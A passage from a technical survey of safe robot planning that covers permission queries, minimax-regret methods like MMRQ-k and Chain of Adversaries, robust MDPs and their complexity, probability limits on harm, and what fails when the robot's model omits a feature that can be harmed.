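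The robot asks about the carpet under Zhang and colleagues' rule, and about the door under the comparison with full knowledge. If it can ask only one question, the door is a poor choice, because permission to open it saves 1 at most, while permission to cross the carpet saves 4. The figures of 9 and 10 come almost entirely from the route that needs two permissions, which the robot can't get with one question. But if the robot can ask again, the door is a reasonable start, since a "yes" makes it worth asking about the box. The 2018 benchmark therefore suits the paper's assumption of a single interruption better than it would suit a longer conversation.

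Maximum regret is not a suitable measure for choosing $k$, because a question's regret depends on which other questions were available. In the same floor plan, the maximum regret of the best question rises from 1 with $k = 1$ to 4 with $k = 2$, when the best question is about the door and the box. The robot can now learn more, but the other questions have improved too. A designer deciding how many features are worth the user's attention needs the loss against full knowledge instead. In the switch example, the maximum loss is 10 if the robot asks nothing, and 6, 2, 1 and 0 if it asks about one, two, three and four features, so most of the benefit comes from the first two.

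### Finding the best question without trying them all

Even with the shorter formula, the robot would have to evaluate every set of $k$ relevant features. Two theorems in the 2018 paper let it skip many of these sets.

Zhang and colleagues call the route that causes a question's maximum regret its adversarial policy. Their theorem on query dominance (Theorem 3) uses this policy to rule out other questions. Suppose the robot has evaluated $Q$ and found its adversarial policy, $\pi'$. Let $Q'$ be another question such that every feature of $\pi'$ it asks about is also in $Q$. If the user allows only what $\pi'$ changes, any permission the robot gets by asking $Q'$ it would also get by asking $Q$. The route $\pi'$ therefore causes at least as much regret for $Q'$ as for $Q$, so the maximum regret of $Q'$ can't be smaller and the robot can skip $Q'$.

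Theorem 2, on sufficient features, gives a condition under which the robot can stop looking for more features to ask about. Suppose a pool has at least $k$ features and, for every $k$-feature question from the pool, the adversarial policy changes no unknown features outside it. Then the best question from the pool is as good as any question about relevant features.

Zhang and colleagues only outline the proof of this, but query dominance gives a short full proof. Let $Q^*$ be the best question, which may include features outside the pool. Let $Q$ contain the features of $Q^*$ that are in the pool, with any other pool features filling the remaining places. The adversarial policy for $Q$ changes only features in the pool, so $Q$ includes every feature in $Q^*$ that this policy changes. By query dominance, the maximum regret of $Q$ is therefore no higher than that of $Q^*$. Since $Q^*$ is the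 best question, $Q$ is equally good.

The algorithm MMRQ-k, short for minimax-regret query with $k$ features, combines the two:

1. Start with any question about $k$ relevant features, and put those features in the pool.
2. Compute the question's maximum regret and find its adversarial policy. Add the unknown features which that policy changes to the pool.
3. Take another $k$-feature question from the pool. If an earlier question dominates it, skip it. Otherwise evaluate it as in step 2.
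4. When no question from the pool remains, ask the one with the smallest maximum regret.

The switch example with $k = 2$ shows how this works from a bad start, a question about the two boxes.

| Question about | Result | Features in the pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| b1, b2 | Maximum regret 10, caused by the carpet route | b1, b2, carpet |
| Carpet, b1 | Maximum regret 6, caused by the route through d2 that moves b1 | b1, b2, carpet, d2 |
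| Carpet, b2 | Skipped, because it asks about neither d2 nor b1 | unchanged |
| d2, b1 | Skipped, because it leaves out the carpet | unchanged |
| d2, b2 | Skipped, because it leaves out the carpet | unchanged |
| Carpet, d2 | Maximum regret 2 | unchanged |

The robot evaluates three of the six questions. It also evaluates three if it starts with the carpet and d2, but for a different reason. The adversarial policy adds b1 to the pool and nothing adds b2, so the robot never evaluates the questions that include b2.

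The saving can be much larger. Suppose each of $n$ carpets lies on its own route to the switch, and number them from the best route to the worst. With $k = 2$, the robot should ask about carpets 1 and 2. A question that omits one of them brings the omitted carpet into the pool. The question about both brings in carpet 3, because its route is the best one left if the user protects the first two. The pool then meets the condition of the theorem, and the robot can ignore the other $n - 3$ carpets. With 100 carpets, the robot evaluates only a handful of the 4,950 pairs. The saving isn't guaranteed, however, since Zhang and colleagues also describe a layout in which the pool grows to include every relevant feature and the algorithm has to evaluate every pair.

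### Chain of Adversaries

A greedy method would be faster still. Viappiani and Boutilier proposed one in 2009 for choosing sets of recommendations, and Zhang and colleagues adapted it to permissions under the name Chain of Adversaries. The robot starts with an empty question. It considers only routes whose features still fit within the limit of $k$, and finds the one that would cause it the most regret if it asked only the current question. It adds that route's features to the question and repeats this until the question is full or no longer changes.

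In the switch example with $k = 2$, the robot first adds the carpet to its question, because the route across the carpet causes a regret of 10. The routes that move a box no longer fit within the limit of two, so the robot then adds d2 for the route around the boxes. It finds the right question in these two steps.

In their talk slides, Zhang and colleagues use an example with three carpets to show how the method can fail. The costs they give appear to correspond to four routes, starting at zero for the route that crosses no carpet.

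| Carpets crossed | Task value |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 20 |
| 1 | 19 |
| 3 | 10 |
| none | 0 |

With $k = 2$, the greedy method finds that the route with the largest gain crosses carpets 1 and 2, so it fills its question with those two. If the user then protects carpet 1, the robot has no useful alternative. A robot that had asked about carpet 3 might have gained 10, so the maximum regret is 10. Asking about carpets 1 and 3 reduces the maximum regret to 1, because the most the robot can miss is the extra gain from also crossing carpet 2.

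The greedy method adds a whole route at a time without checking how much each carpet on it contributes. Carpet 2 is worth only 1 to a robot that already has permission to cross carpet 1, and nothing to a robot that does not. Recommender systems have a similar fault when they list the $k$ products with the highest expected value. Viappiani and Boutilier point out that a user is generally better served by options that suit different tastes she might have than by such a list.

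MMRQ-k can start from the greedy question, as it does in Zhang and colleagues' implementation. In the three-carpet example, the adversarial policy for carpets 1 and 2 crosses carpet 3, so carpet 3 enters the pool and the algorithm then finds the right pair.

### Tests on a grid with ten carpets

Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on a 6 by 6 grid much like the one in their 2020 tests. Ten carpets lie at random places, and at each step the robot can move north, east or northeast. Crossing a carpet carries no penalty, while every other cell carries a random penalty between 0 and 1, so the robot generally prefers to cross the carpets. The left column and the top row never have carpets, which guarantees one safe path. The robot asks a single question before it moves. The results cover 1,500 trials with different carpet positions.

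They compared six methods:

| Method | How it picks the $k$ features |
|---|---|
| Brute force | Evaluates every set of $k$ relevant features |
| MMRQ-k | Uses the two theorems to skip some of them |
| Chain of Adversaries | Adds the features of one route after another |
| Random, relevant | Picks relevant features at random |
| Random | Picks unknown features at random |
| No question | Asks nothing useful |

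Each question's maximum regret is rescaled so that results can be compared across floor plans. The best possible question scores 0, and a question about features that are irrelevant or already known to the robot scores 1. In the switch example with $k = 2$, the best question has a maximum regret of 2 and a useless one has 10. The question about the carpet and b1 has a maximum regret of 6, so it scores 0.5.

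MMRQ-k found a minimax-regret question in every case, as the theorems guarantee. It was also much faster than brute force, whose computing time rose so steeply with $k$ that Zhang and colleagues show it only up to $k = 3$. Chain of Adversaries was faster than both. Its questions were often the best for small $k$, but they got worse as $k$ grew. When $k$ was close to ten, the total number of carpets, every method that asked a question did well because there was little left to choose.

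Similarly, when there were at most $k$ relevant features, the robot could ask about all of them, so every method that picked from the relevant features was optimal. MMRQ-k had the greatest advantage when there were many more relevant features than the robot could ask about. In the published results, its advantage was largest at $k = 4$ with ten relevant features, where the robot could choose from 210 sets of four features to ask about.

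The experiment scores each question by its maximum regret, which is the quantity that MMRQ-k minimizes, so no other method could have beaten it. The results are therefore weaker evidence for the merits of minimax regret than they may seem. They do show how far a simpler method falls short on this measure and how much computing time the theorems save. They don't show whether users would be better served, which depends on how often the worst case comes up.

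### If the user says yes with probability p

Zhang and colleagues also compared the average regret of the questions, assuming that the user allows each change with the same probability $p$. They report the results in a few sentences, without figures. When $p$ was very low, the choice of method made little difference because asking rarely helped. When $p$ was close to 1, Chain of Adversaries matched MMRQ-k. For values in between, MMRQ-k did better.

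The three-carpet example shows why. The greedy question, about carpets 1 and 2, gives an average task value of $19p + p^2$, while the minimax-regret question, about carpets 1 and 3, gives $19p + 10p(1 - p)$.

| Chance that the user allows each carpet | Average value, asking about 1 and 2 | Average value, asking about 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.91 | 2.80 |
| 0.5 | 9.75 | 12.00 |
| 0.95 | 18.95 | 18.53 |

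The greedy question is better only if $p$ is above 10/11, or about 0.91. If the user will almost certainly allow everything, the robot may as well ask for its preferred route. At lower values of $p$, it needs an alternative in case the user says no.

This somewhat supports minimax regret as a rule of thumb for a robot that knows nothing about its user. But the test gives every feature the same $p$, while real features have different ones. Suppose the robot in the switch example can ask one question, and experience suggests that one user in twenty would allow a dirty carpet while nine in ten would let it open d2. Asking about the carpet then gains 0.5 on average, and asking about the door gains 3.6. The minimax-regret robot still asks about the carpet because it ignores this evidence.

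A robot that has such probabilities can choose its question by the expected value of information, which is the average improvement in its performance from knowing the answer. *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems* (Cohn, 2016), a thesis supervised by Durfee and Singh, developed methods for this. The difficulty is that the robot has to plan how it would behave after every possible answer to every question it might ask. The 2018 method also plans for hypothetical answers, but it does so only once, when it compiles the dominating policies, and then reuses that list for every question.

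Cohn also proved that if the robot may ask any one question with up to a set number of possible answers, the best question asks the user to choose from a list of ways for the robot to behave. In a related result, Viappiani and Boutilier showed that, under very general assumptions, the best set of items to recommend is also the best set to ask the user to choose from. This holds for both expected value and regret.

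A permission query about the carpet and d2 has four possible answers but leads to only three routes, because once the user allows the carpet, the answer about the door makes no difference. The robot could instead ask the user to choose the first acceptable route from a list of four: the carpet route, the route through d2 that moves b1, the route around the boxes, and the long way. This would reduce its largest loss compared with full knowledge from 2 to 1. But the user would have to consider three features instead of two and know what each route changes.

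The wording of such a list matters for safety. A user who only says which of two routes she prefers may dislike both, so her choice does not give permission for either. This is less of a problem in a shop, where a customer who dislikes both items can leave.

Probabilities also help with wrong answers. Viappiani and Boutilier say the main limitation of minimax regret is that it can't deal naturally with noisy responses, and Regan and Boutilier listed the same problem as future work. A mistaken answer about a product leads to a poor recommendation, but a mistaken "yes" to a robot lets it change a feature the user cares about. The 2018 method can't account for the chance that a "yes" is mistaken, and a larger $k$ gives the user more chances to make that mistake.

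The later paper *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses questions to learn penalties, rather than permissions, for side effects that come from an incomplete reward function. Its agent acts on estimates of what the user minds, whereas Zhang and colleagues' robot acts only on what the user has said.

### When one answer bears on another

The 2018 method, like the 2020 one, assumes permissions are independent of one another. Zhang and colleagues left relaxing this assumption to future work.

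The independence assumption affects the choice of question as well as the number of questions. The short formula for maximum regret depends on this assumption because the adversary must be able to free one feature and lock all the others. Suppose the robot in the switch example may ask about three features and knows for certain that the two boxes have the same status. Asking about the carpet, d2 and b2 then tells the robot all it needs to know, so the question's maximum regret is zero. The formula gives the same question a maximum regret of 2, because it assumes the adversary can free b1 and lock b2.

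Assuming that the permissions are independent is still the cautious choice. If the robot assumes the boxes are alike, and b1 turns out to hold the user's glassware, permission to move b2 leads it to break something it never asked about. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest inferring one permission from another only when the correlation is guaranteed. A pattern that holds for most users could help the robot decide what to ask next, but it should not count as permission.

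Answers are also connected when features are revertible and the robot may have to shut d2 again before the episode ends. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with such features, MMRQ-k's advantage over Chain of Adversaries grew. The greedy method used both questions on the door, to find out whether the robot could walk through and leave it open. MMRQ-k used one question to ask whether the door was locked and the other to ask whether the carpet was locked.

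Suppose the route through d2 is worth 6 if the robot leaves the door open and 5 if the robot shuts it, the carpet route is worth 3, and the long way is worth 0. If the robot asks only about the door and the user wants it kept shut throughout, the robot misses the 3 it might have gained by crossing the carpet. If it asks about both the door and the carpet, it can lose at most 1, by taking an extra step to shut a door it could have left open. That loss is small enough that the robot need not also ask whether it may leave the door open.

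### Larger houses and rougher methods

In a larger house, the robot may be unable to compute all the dominating policies, or even to find the best policy for a given set of permissions. As one remedy, Zhang and colleagues suggest leaving out, from the start, policies that change more than $k$ unknown features, since the robot can't ask about more than $k$. The short formula implies that this loses nothing for a single question. The formula compares the robot only with routes that need at most $k$ permissions, and any route the robot could fall back on also needs at most $k$. With $k = 1$ in the switch example, the robot can ignore both routes that move a box.

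Other shortcuts do lower the quality of the question. If the robot treats similar features as one, or uses approximate values for its routes, it may ask about the door when it should have asked about the carpet, and then take a slower route than it might have. It still can't do worse on the task than before it asked if it computes its final policy exactly, because the long way remains available whatever the user says. A designer with limited computing time should therefore approximate the choice of question and keep the last planning step exact, since safety depends only on that step.

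## What happens when the transition probabilities are uncertain too?

The methods described so far, including the prohibition, assume that the robot knows its transition probabilities. Suppose instead that the user certainly minds a dirty carpet, with a penalty of 25, but the robot knows only that its wheels have between a 1% and a 50% chance of dirtying it. Crossing saves 10, so its expected value is between −2.5 and 9.75, while the long way is still worth 0. The maximum regret is 9.75 for the long way and 2.5 for crossing. The robot therefore crosses under minimax regret, but stays off the carpet under maximin or the prohibition.

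### Sets of models

An uncertain MDP is a set $\mathcal{U}$ of MDPs that share the same states and actions, and one MDP in the set is the true one. Maximum regret is defined as before, with the models $M$ in the set in place of situations. The set may be finite, with one complete model for each possible state of the house, or continuous, as when a probability can lie anywhere in an interval. Researchers usually call the continuous case a robust MDP.

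A set is rectangular if the uncertainty about one action in one state places no restriction on the uncertainty anywhere else. Every combination of possibilities is then itself possible:

$$\mathcal{U} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{U}_{s,a}$$

Suppose someone has spilled juice in either the hall or the study, but not both. The quick route crosses a carpet in each room and saves 10, and a stain on either carpet costs 6. Taking it will stain exactly one carpet, so the route is worth 4 wherever the juice is. A rectangular model treats the two rooms independently, so it allows two stains, which would make the route worth −2. A maximin robot that uses this model therefore takes the long way, even though the quick route is better in both possible cases.

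Planners accept this distortion because it makes the worst case easy to compute. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain that finding a maximin policy is NP-hard for general sets of transition probabilities but efficient for rectangular ones. The planner repeatedly updates the value of each state, assuming the worst probabilities for each action:

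$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{T \in \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} T(s')\, V(s') \Big]$$

This works because the worst probabilities at one door don't depend on which probabilities hold at another.

### Why regret is harder than worst-case value

Regret compares two policies in the same model, so the worst model has to be bad for the robot's policy and good for some alternative. If both policies use the same stiff door, making the door stiffer hurts both, and whether regret rises or falls depends on what each policy does afterwards.

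A small example in Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, has this structure. In household terms, two policies try a door that stays shut with an unknown probability $x$ and otherwise opens onto something worth 2. If the door stays shut, the first policy steps back and tries again, while the second gives up. With a discount factor of 1/2, their values are

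$$V_1 = \frac{1-x}{1-x/4}, \qquad V_2 = 1-x, \qquad V_1 - V_2 = \frac{x(1-x)}{4-x}$$

If $x$ is 0, the door opens at once and neither policy needs a second try. If $x$ is 1, it never opens and trying again is useless. The difference is largest at $x = 4 - 2\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.54, where it is about 0.07. When only the rewards are uncertain, a planner can find the maximum regret by checking the corners of the feasible set. Here both ends of the interval give a difference of zero, so checking only the ends would miss the maximum.

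Engelen and colleagues prove that comparing two given policies is easy if they share no uncertain action, because the planner can evaluate each separately. If they do share one, the comparison is coNP-hard, so no known algorithm handles every case in polynomial time. This is true even for rectangular sets, so rectangularity does not make regret tractable as it does maximin.

### The myopic approximation and the regret Bellman equation

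In 2013 Ahmed and colleagues proposed two ways to minimize maximum regret over a finite list of models. The first is a mixed-integer program that finds the best deterministic policy whose actions depend only on the current state. It is exact but scales poorly. The second replaces regret with an approximation called cumulative expected myopic regret, which adds up, over every step, the difference between the chosen action's immediate cost and the lowest immediate cost available.

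The approximation ignores where an action leads. Suppose the robot can turn left at a cost of 1 and finish, or turn right at no cost into a corridor where the only way forward costs 5. Turning right has a true regret of 4, but its myopic regret is zero because it is the lowest-cost first step and the second step has no alternative.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, corrected this by comparing each action with the best that the robot could still achieve overall. They work with tasks in which the robot minimizes the total cost of reaching a goal. If $C(s,a)$ is the expected cost of an action and $V^*(s)$ the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from state $s$, the loss due to a single action is

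$$Q^{gap}(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

and the regret of a policy satisfies

$$reg(s,\pi) = \sum_a \pi(s,a)\Big[Q^{gap}(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, reg(s',\pi)\Big]$$

In the corridor example, the gap for turning right is 0 + 5 − 1 = 4, so the equation gives the true regret. The equation is exact for any single model, provided the policy always reaches the goal.

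With several models, the planner can work backwards from the goal, choosing in each state the action whose regret is smallest when an adversary picks the worst model for that step. This does not always appear to give the exact minimax-regret policy when the uncertainties are independent (rectangular), although Rigter and colleagues claim that it does.

Suppose the robot can either cross a carpet and finish, or go on without penalty to a second choice between a door and a detour. It receives a penalty of 1 if crossing the carpet leaves a mark or if opening the door scrapes the floor, and no penalty otherwise for either action. The detour always has a penalty of 0.6. Whether the carpet gets marked is independent of whether the door scrapes the floor.

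| Plan | True maximum regret | Maximum regret with a new adversary at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the carpet | 1 | 1 |
| Go on and open the door | 1 | 1 |
| Go on and take the detour | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The detour is the best of the three plans, but the step-by-step method rejects it. At the first choice, going on looks worst if the carpet is harmless and the door scrapes the floor, and the gap is 0.6. At the second choice, the detour looks worst if the door does not scrape, and the gap is again 0.6. The method adds the two gaps, although the door cannot both scrape and not scrape in the same model. Independence lets the adversary choose the carpet and the door separately, but the gap at the first choice depends on both because $V^*$ depends on the whole model.

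The method also can't benefit from random choice, because its adversary picks the model after seeing the robot's action. Even in the earlier example with a penalty of 15, which has a single decision and independent costs, tossing a coin lowered the maximum regret from 5 to 3.33. So the step-by-step figure is best read as an upper bound on the true maximum regret.

### Holding the model fixed for n steps

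Rigter and colleagues do not claim that the step-by-step figure is exact when uncertainties are linked. They bound its excess by an amount that disappears as the models become alike and grows with the length of the task. They reduce the excess by restricting the adversary. The robot commits to a plan for $n$ steps, called an option, and the adversary must keep one model for all $n$ steps before switching. With $n = 2$, this gives the correct answer in the carpet, door and detour example, because the door can no longer scrape at one step and not at the next.

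Multiplying $n$ by a whole number never raises the smallest upper bound the robot can achieve, and as $n$ grows without limit, the method approaches the original problem. But the planner must solve a mixed-integer program for every state in every round of updates, and the program's size grows exponentially with $n$.

Rigter and colleagues tested their method on treating patients who respond differently, on rescue work among swamps and obstacles at uncertain locations, and on guiding an underwater glider in the Norwegian Sea with twelve hourly forecasts of the currents. All three problems have linked uncertainties, so the results do not depend on the doubtful claim. Larger values of $n$ gave substantially lower maximum regret, and the myopic approximation of Ahmed and colleagues did poorly. The mixed-integer program did well on small problems, but Rigter and colleagues' method outperformed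 it at larger $n$. They attribute this to memory, since their method lets the action within an option depend on how many steps have passed, while the mixed-integer program is limited to policies that depend only on the state.

### An exact search over a list of models

In August 2026, *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* proved that finding even one deterministic policy with the smallest maximum regret over a finite list of models is NP-hard. The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a planning problem. In 3-SAT, the goal is to set true-or-false variables so that every clause in a list holds, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true".

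The translated problem has one state for each variable and one model for each clause. In each state, the agent's action sets that state's variable to true or false. In each model, the agent earns a reward if its settings satisfy that model's clause. Any one clause is easy to satisfy, so the best policy for each model earns the reward. A policy has zero regret in every model only if its settings satisfy all the clauses, so finding such a policy solves the puzzle.

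The paper's algorithm, KAPS, nevertheless solves many moderate problems exactly. It searches through policies one state and action at a time, branching on whether the policy must or must not take that action in that state. For each set of restrictions, it finds the best restricted policy for every model separately. The largest loss among these policies is a lower bound on regret, since no single policy under those restrictions can do better in any model than the policy tailored to it. If the bound is no lower than the regret of the best complete policy found so far, KAPS discards the branch.

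The paper compared KAPS with earlier methods on 13 problems, allowing each method five minutes. KAPS proved its answer optimal on nine, and the mixed-integer program did so on three. The table gives the maximum regret on five of the problems.

| Problem | States | Models | Rigter and colleagues' method, n = 3 | Mixed-integer program | KAPS | Result for KAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster rescue | 32 | 12 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 | Optimal, 1 second |
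| Disaster rescue, large | 100 | 20 | 1.18 | 9.28 | 1.06 | Up to 14.2% above the optimum's lower bound, relative to its own value |
| Frozen lake, 6 by 6 | 36 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.70 | Up to 5.7%, on the same measure |
| Maintenance, large | 501 | 18 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.9 | Optimal, 9 seconds |
| Taxi | 501 | 6 | 38.9 | 21.3 | 12.5 | Optimal, 197 seconds |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Rigter and colleagues' method because every policy could depend only on the current state, so the method couldn't use the memory that had helped it most. The policies were also all deterministic, so a robot allowed to randomize its choices could do better than even the optimal figures.

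### Preparing several policies

KAPS can also prepare a small set of policies, assuming someone identifies the true model before the robot starts. On the smallest frozen-lake problem, where the holes in the ice may have any of seven layouts, the best single policy has a maximum regret of 1, and two policies reduce it to zero. On every benchmark, adding a second policy reduced maximum regret more than adding any later one.

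Engelen and colleagues study the same idea for continuous sets. In their example, a motor slips by an unknown amount $p$ between 0 and 1, and the controller chooses a calibration $c$ from 0, 1/8, 2/8, ..., 1. The chance of success is $1 - (p-c)^2$. The best single calibration is 1/2, which has a maximum regret of 1/4 because $p$ may be 0 or 1. If the controller prepares three calibrations, 0, 1/2 and 1, the slip is at most 1/4 from the nearest one, so the maximum regret falls to 1/16. With five calibrations, spaced 1/4 apart, it falls to 1/64.

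These figures also assume that the controller picks the right calibration. Engelen and colleagues tested that assumption separately by letting a standard trial-and-error algorithm choose among prepared policies for cooling a data centre. With ten policies, only about half the runs had identified the best one after 10,000 trials, although the recommended policies were almost as good. A household robot could hardly use this method to learn which of its policies dirties the carpet. It would need a harmless test, such as running its wheels over a doormat it is allowed to dirty.

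The paper's main results classify how hard these problems are, using two complexity classes from the theory of real numbers. A problem that is ∀ℝ-complete is as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real values of its variables. A problem that is ∃∀ℝ-complete is as hard as deciding whether one can set some of the variables so that the statement holds for all real values of the rest. Algorithms can solve problems in both classes using a polynomial amount of memory, but the known ones may take exponential time.

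| Task | Rectangular sets | General sets |
|---|---|---|
| Check the maximum regret of one given policy | coNP-hard | ∀ℝ-complete |
| Check the maximum regret of a given set of policies | ∀ℝ-complete | ∀ℝ-complete |
| Find one policy within a regret limit | NP-hard and coNP-hard | ∀ℝ-hard |
| Find a set of at most $k$ policies within a regret limit | Hard already for one policy; exact class open | ∃∀ℝ-complete |

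The first row matters most for safety. If a manufacturer claims that a robot's policy has a maximum regret of at most 5, an inspector who has the policy still has no way to check the claim efficiently in all cases, even if the uncertainties are independent.

### A ban depends on what is possible

The prohibition of Zhang, Durfee and Singh is much easier to check. Under uncertain transitions, it has to hold in every model that might be true, so the probability of reaching a forbidden state must be zero in each of them. The probability of any particular path is a product:

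$$\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T_M(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

A product is zero exactly when one of its factors is zero. Whether a policy obeys the ban therefore depends only on which actions it might take and which transitions are possible, and not on how likely they are. This gives a simple procedure for rectangular sets:

1. Mark every forbidden state.
2. Strike out every action that could lead to a marked state in at least one model.
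3. Mark every state with no actions left, and return to step 2 until nothing changes.

If the procedure marks the initial state, the robot has no safe policy. Otherwise none of the remaining actions endangers the carpet, and the robot can choose among them by maximin, minimax regret or a best guess at the probabilities. The procedure needs at most one round for each state.

The procedure may rule out too much when uncertainties are linked. Suppose that either the hall floor is wet or the carpet lacks stain protection, but not both. The robot can wet its wheels only in the first case, and wet wheels can stain the carpet only in the second, so the robot will never stain the carpet. But the procedure combines the two cases into a path that no single model allows, so it keeps the robot off the carpet. A planner can avoid this by checking a proposed policy against each model separately.

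Because the ban ignores probabilities, even large errors in them don't affect it. If the designer believes that the carpet gets dirty one time in a thousand and the true figure is one in two, the robot still stays off. But the ban can fail if the model is wrong about what is possible. If dry wheels never leave marks in the model but sometimes do in reality, the robot will cross without asking.

Data alone can't show that a side effect is impossible. After a thousand clean crossings, the chance of a stain could still be one in ten thousand. Statistical methods therefore often allow every probability distribution within some distance of the estimate. If that distance permits moving even 1% of the probability to any state, then opening a drawer in the kitchen might dirty the carpet in the hall, and the ban forbids every action. A designer who wants a usable robot has to rule out some effects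 using other knowledge, such as the fact that the drawer is nowhere near the carpet.

In the 2018 method, uncertain transitions would also change which permissions a route needs. If the robot might bump box b2 while walking around the boxes, that route needs permission for b2 as well as for door d2. Asking about the carpet and d2, the best pair in the original example, would then no longer make that route available. The exact probabilities would still affect the task values the robot uses to rank its questions, but errors in those values would only waste time.

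### A limit on the probability of harm

If the designer replaces the ban with a small limit on harm, such as at most a 5% chance of a dirty carpet in every possible model, the transition probabilities matter again.

| Possible chance that crossing dirties the carpet | Under a ban | With a limit of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 50% | Never cross | Cross at most one time in ten |
| 1% to 4% | Never cross | May always cross |
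| 0% to 4% | Never cross | May always cross |
| 0% | May always cross | May always cross |

In the first row, a robot that crosses one time in ten causes harm with a probability of at most 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Better data can move it to the second row, where it may cross freely, but would make no difference under the ban. The limit applies to each job separately, so a robot that crosses on each of 50 jobs, with a 4% chance of a stain each time, has an 87% chance of staining the carpet at least once.

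Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017) studied regret under a constraint of this kind in *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*. (This is not the Zhang who led the 2018 and 2020 papers, but Durfee and Singh worked on all three.) Their agent has promised another agent to be in a certain set of states at time $T$ with probability at least $p$, for example to have freed a shared tool by then. The promise must hold in every model on a finite list. Among the policies that keep it, the agent chooses the one with the smallest maximum regret, measured against the best policy that also keeps the promise.

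That choice of benchmark matters for side effects. Suppose crossing can dirty the carpet in one model but not in another. The robot's regret for taking the long way is 10 if it is compared with a policy that may cross in the harmless model, even though the ban left it no choice, and zero if it is compared only with policies that obey the ban in both models. The larger figure is more useful for deciding whether to find out which model is true.

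The promise covers only the state at time $T$, whereas the ban covers every step. If the carpet gets dirty and stays dirty, the state at $T$ will show it, but the robot could open a locked door and shut it again before then. If the designer adds a feature that records whether the door has ever been open, the promise becomes a ban when $p = 1$.

The 2017 agent also learns by ruling out models that don't fit what it observes. In one test with 13 steps and unknown rewards, the best deterministic policy that ignored its observations had a maximum regret of 22. Letting the agent use what it learned in the first three steps reduced this to 5.

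Learning complicates a promise with $p$ below 1. Zhang and colleagues' 2017 paper gives an example in which the agent promises to reach a state with a probability of at least 0.8, then has bad luck on its first step and can no longer find any plan with that chance of success. The agent has not broken its promise, which was about the average over good and bad luck, but it can't plan again with the same limit. The paper replaces 0.8 with whatever chance the original plan would still have had at that point. A ban does not have this problem, because if the overall chance of harm is zero, it is still zero after anything that can happen along the way.

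### Regret against a known baseline

The best policy in hindsight is not the only possible benchmark. In 2016, Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, compared a new policy with the one already in use. They look for the policy whose smallest possible improvement over this baseline is as large as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{M \in \mathcal{U}}\, \big[V(\pi; M) - V(\pi_B; M)\big]$$

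The result can't be negative, because the robot can always keep the baseline $\pi_B$, which improves on itself by exactly zero.

A common alternative accepts the new policy only if its worst value exceeds the baseline's best value. One of the paper's examples, put in household terms, shows why this is too strict. The robot has found a new route that saves 1 in the hall, and both the old and new routes then go through a door that may be worth +10 or −10. The new route is better by 1 either way, but the test rejects it because the new route's worst value, 1 − 10 = −9, is below the old route's best value, 10.

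Random choice can help here too. Another of the paper's examples has two models. One new action improves on the baseline by 1 in the first model and by 0 in the second, and another does the reverse. Neither action guarantees any improvement, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected improvement of 1/2 in either model.

Petrik and colleagues showed that the problem becomes easy if the baseline's transition probabilities are known exactly, because the worst case for the comparison is then the worst case for the new policy. This assumption is fairly natural for a robot that has taken the long way hundreds of times. Without it, they argued, the problem is NP-hard even for rectangular sets. Engelen and colleagues note that the original proof placed an extra restriction on the policies, and they prove without it that comparing policies is hard.

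Petrik and colleagues call a policy "safe" if it performs at least as well as the baseline. If performance is measured by task value alone, crossing the user's carpet can count as a safe improvement. A designer concerned with side effects would need to include them in the measure or apply the ban first.

### Using the factored structure

The factored form suits the ban particularly well because it lists the features that each action can affect, and under what conditions. If opening the drawer can't affect the carpet, the carpet isn't on that action's list, however uncertain the remaining probabilities are. The designer can then use wide intervals for the effects on the list without making every action suspect.

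Planners can also use this structure to save computation. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* mentions a 2026 method by Schnitzer, Abate and Parker for solving and learning robust factored MDPs, and groups it with work that mostly maximizes worst-case value. The regret methods still list states one by one. The largest problem in Engelen and colleagues' tests has 1,813 states, fewer than the 2,048 that eleven yes-or-no features would produce.

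The tests in Rigter et al., Engelen et al., the KAPS paper and the 2017 paper on commitments score policies on the rewards or costs of the assigned task. None of them measures side effects on features the task leaves out.

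## What happens when the model leaves out the feature that is harmed?

A ban on dirtying the carpet works even if the robot has the wrong probability of dirtying it, but it has no effect if the robot's model leaves out the carpet. Suppose the designer of the robot in the switch example listed the doors, the boxes and the switch as features but forgot the carpet's cleanliness. The robot would then plan the quickest route, which crosses the carpet, as if it crossed bare floor.

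### The missing carpet

The robot's linear program now returns the carpet route, worth 10, as safe when every unknown feature is locked. DomPolicies finds the same route when every unknown feature is free, and stops because the route changes none of them. No permission could lead to a better route, so the robot has no reason to ask for one.

| | Carpet in the model | Carpet missing |
|---|---|---|
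| Linear programs that DomPolicies solves | 5 | 1 |
| Relevant features | 4 | 0 |
| Route if the robot asks nothing | The long way | Across the carpet |
| Best single question | Carpet | None worth asking |
| Maximum regret of that question | 4 | 0 |

If the user attaches a penalty of 25 to a dirty carpet, the route is really worth −15, 15 less than the long way, but the robot cannot tell this from its calculation.

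A robot that chooses its route by minimax regret makes the same mistake. In its model, the carpet route is worth 10 whatever the user thinks of doors and boxes, and no other route is worth more than 6, so the carpet route's maximum regret is zero. The robot computes maximum regret only over the situations its model can represent, so the result limits its loss only if the true situation is one of them. Wider intervals for the other penalties don't help. An uncertain MDP doesn't help either, because all its models share the same states.

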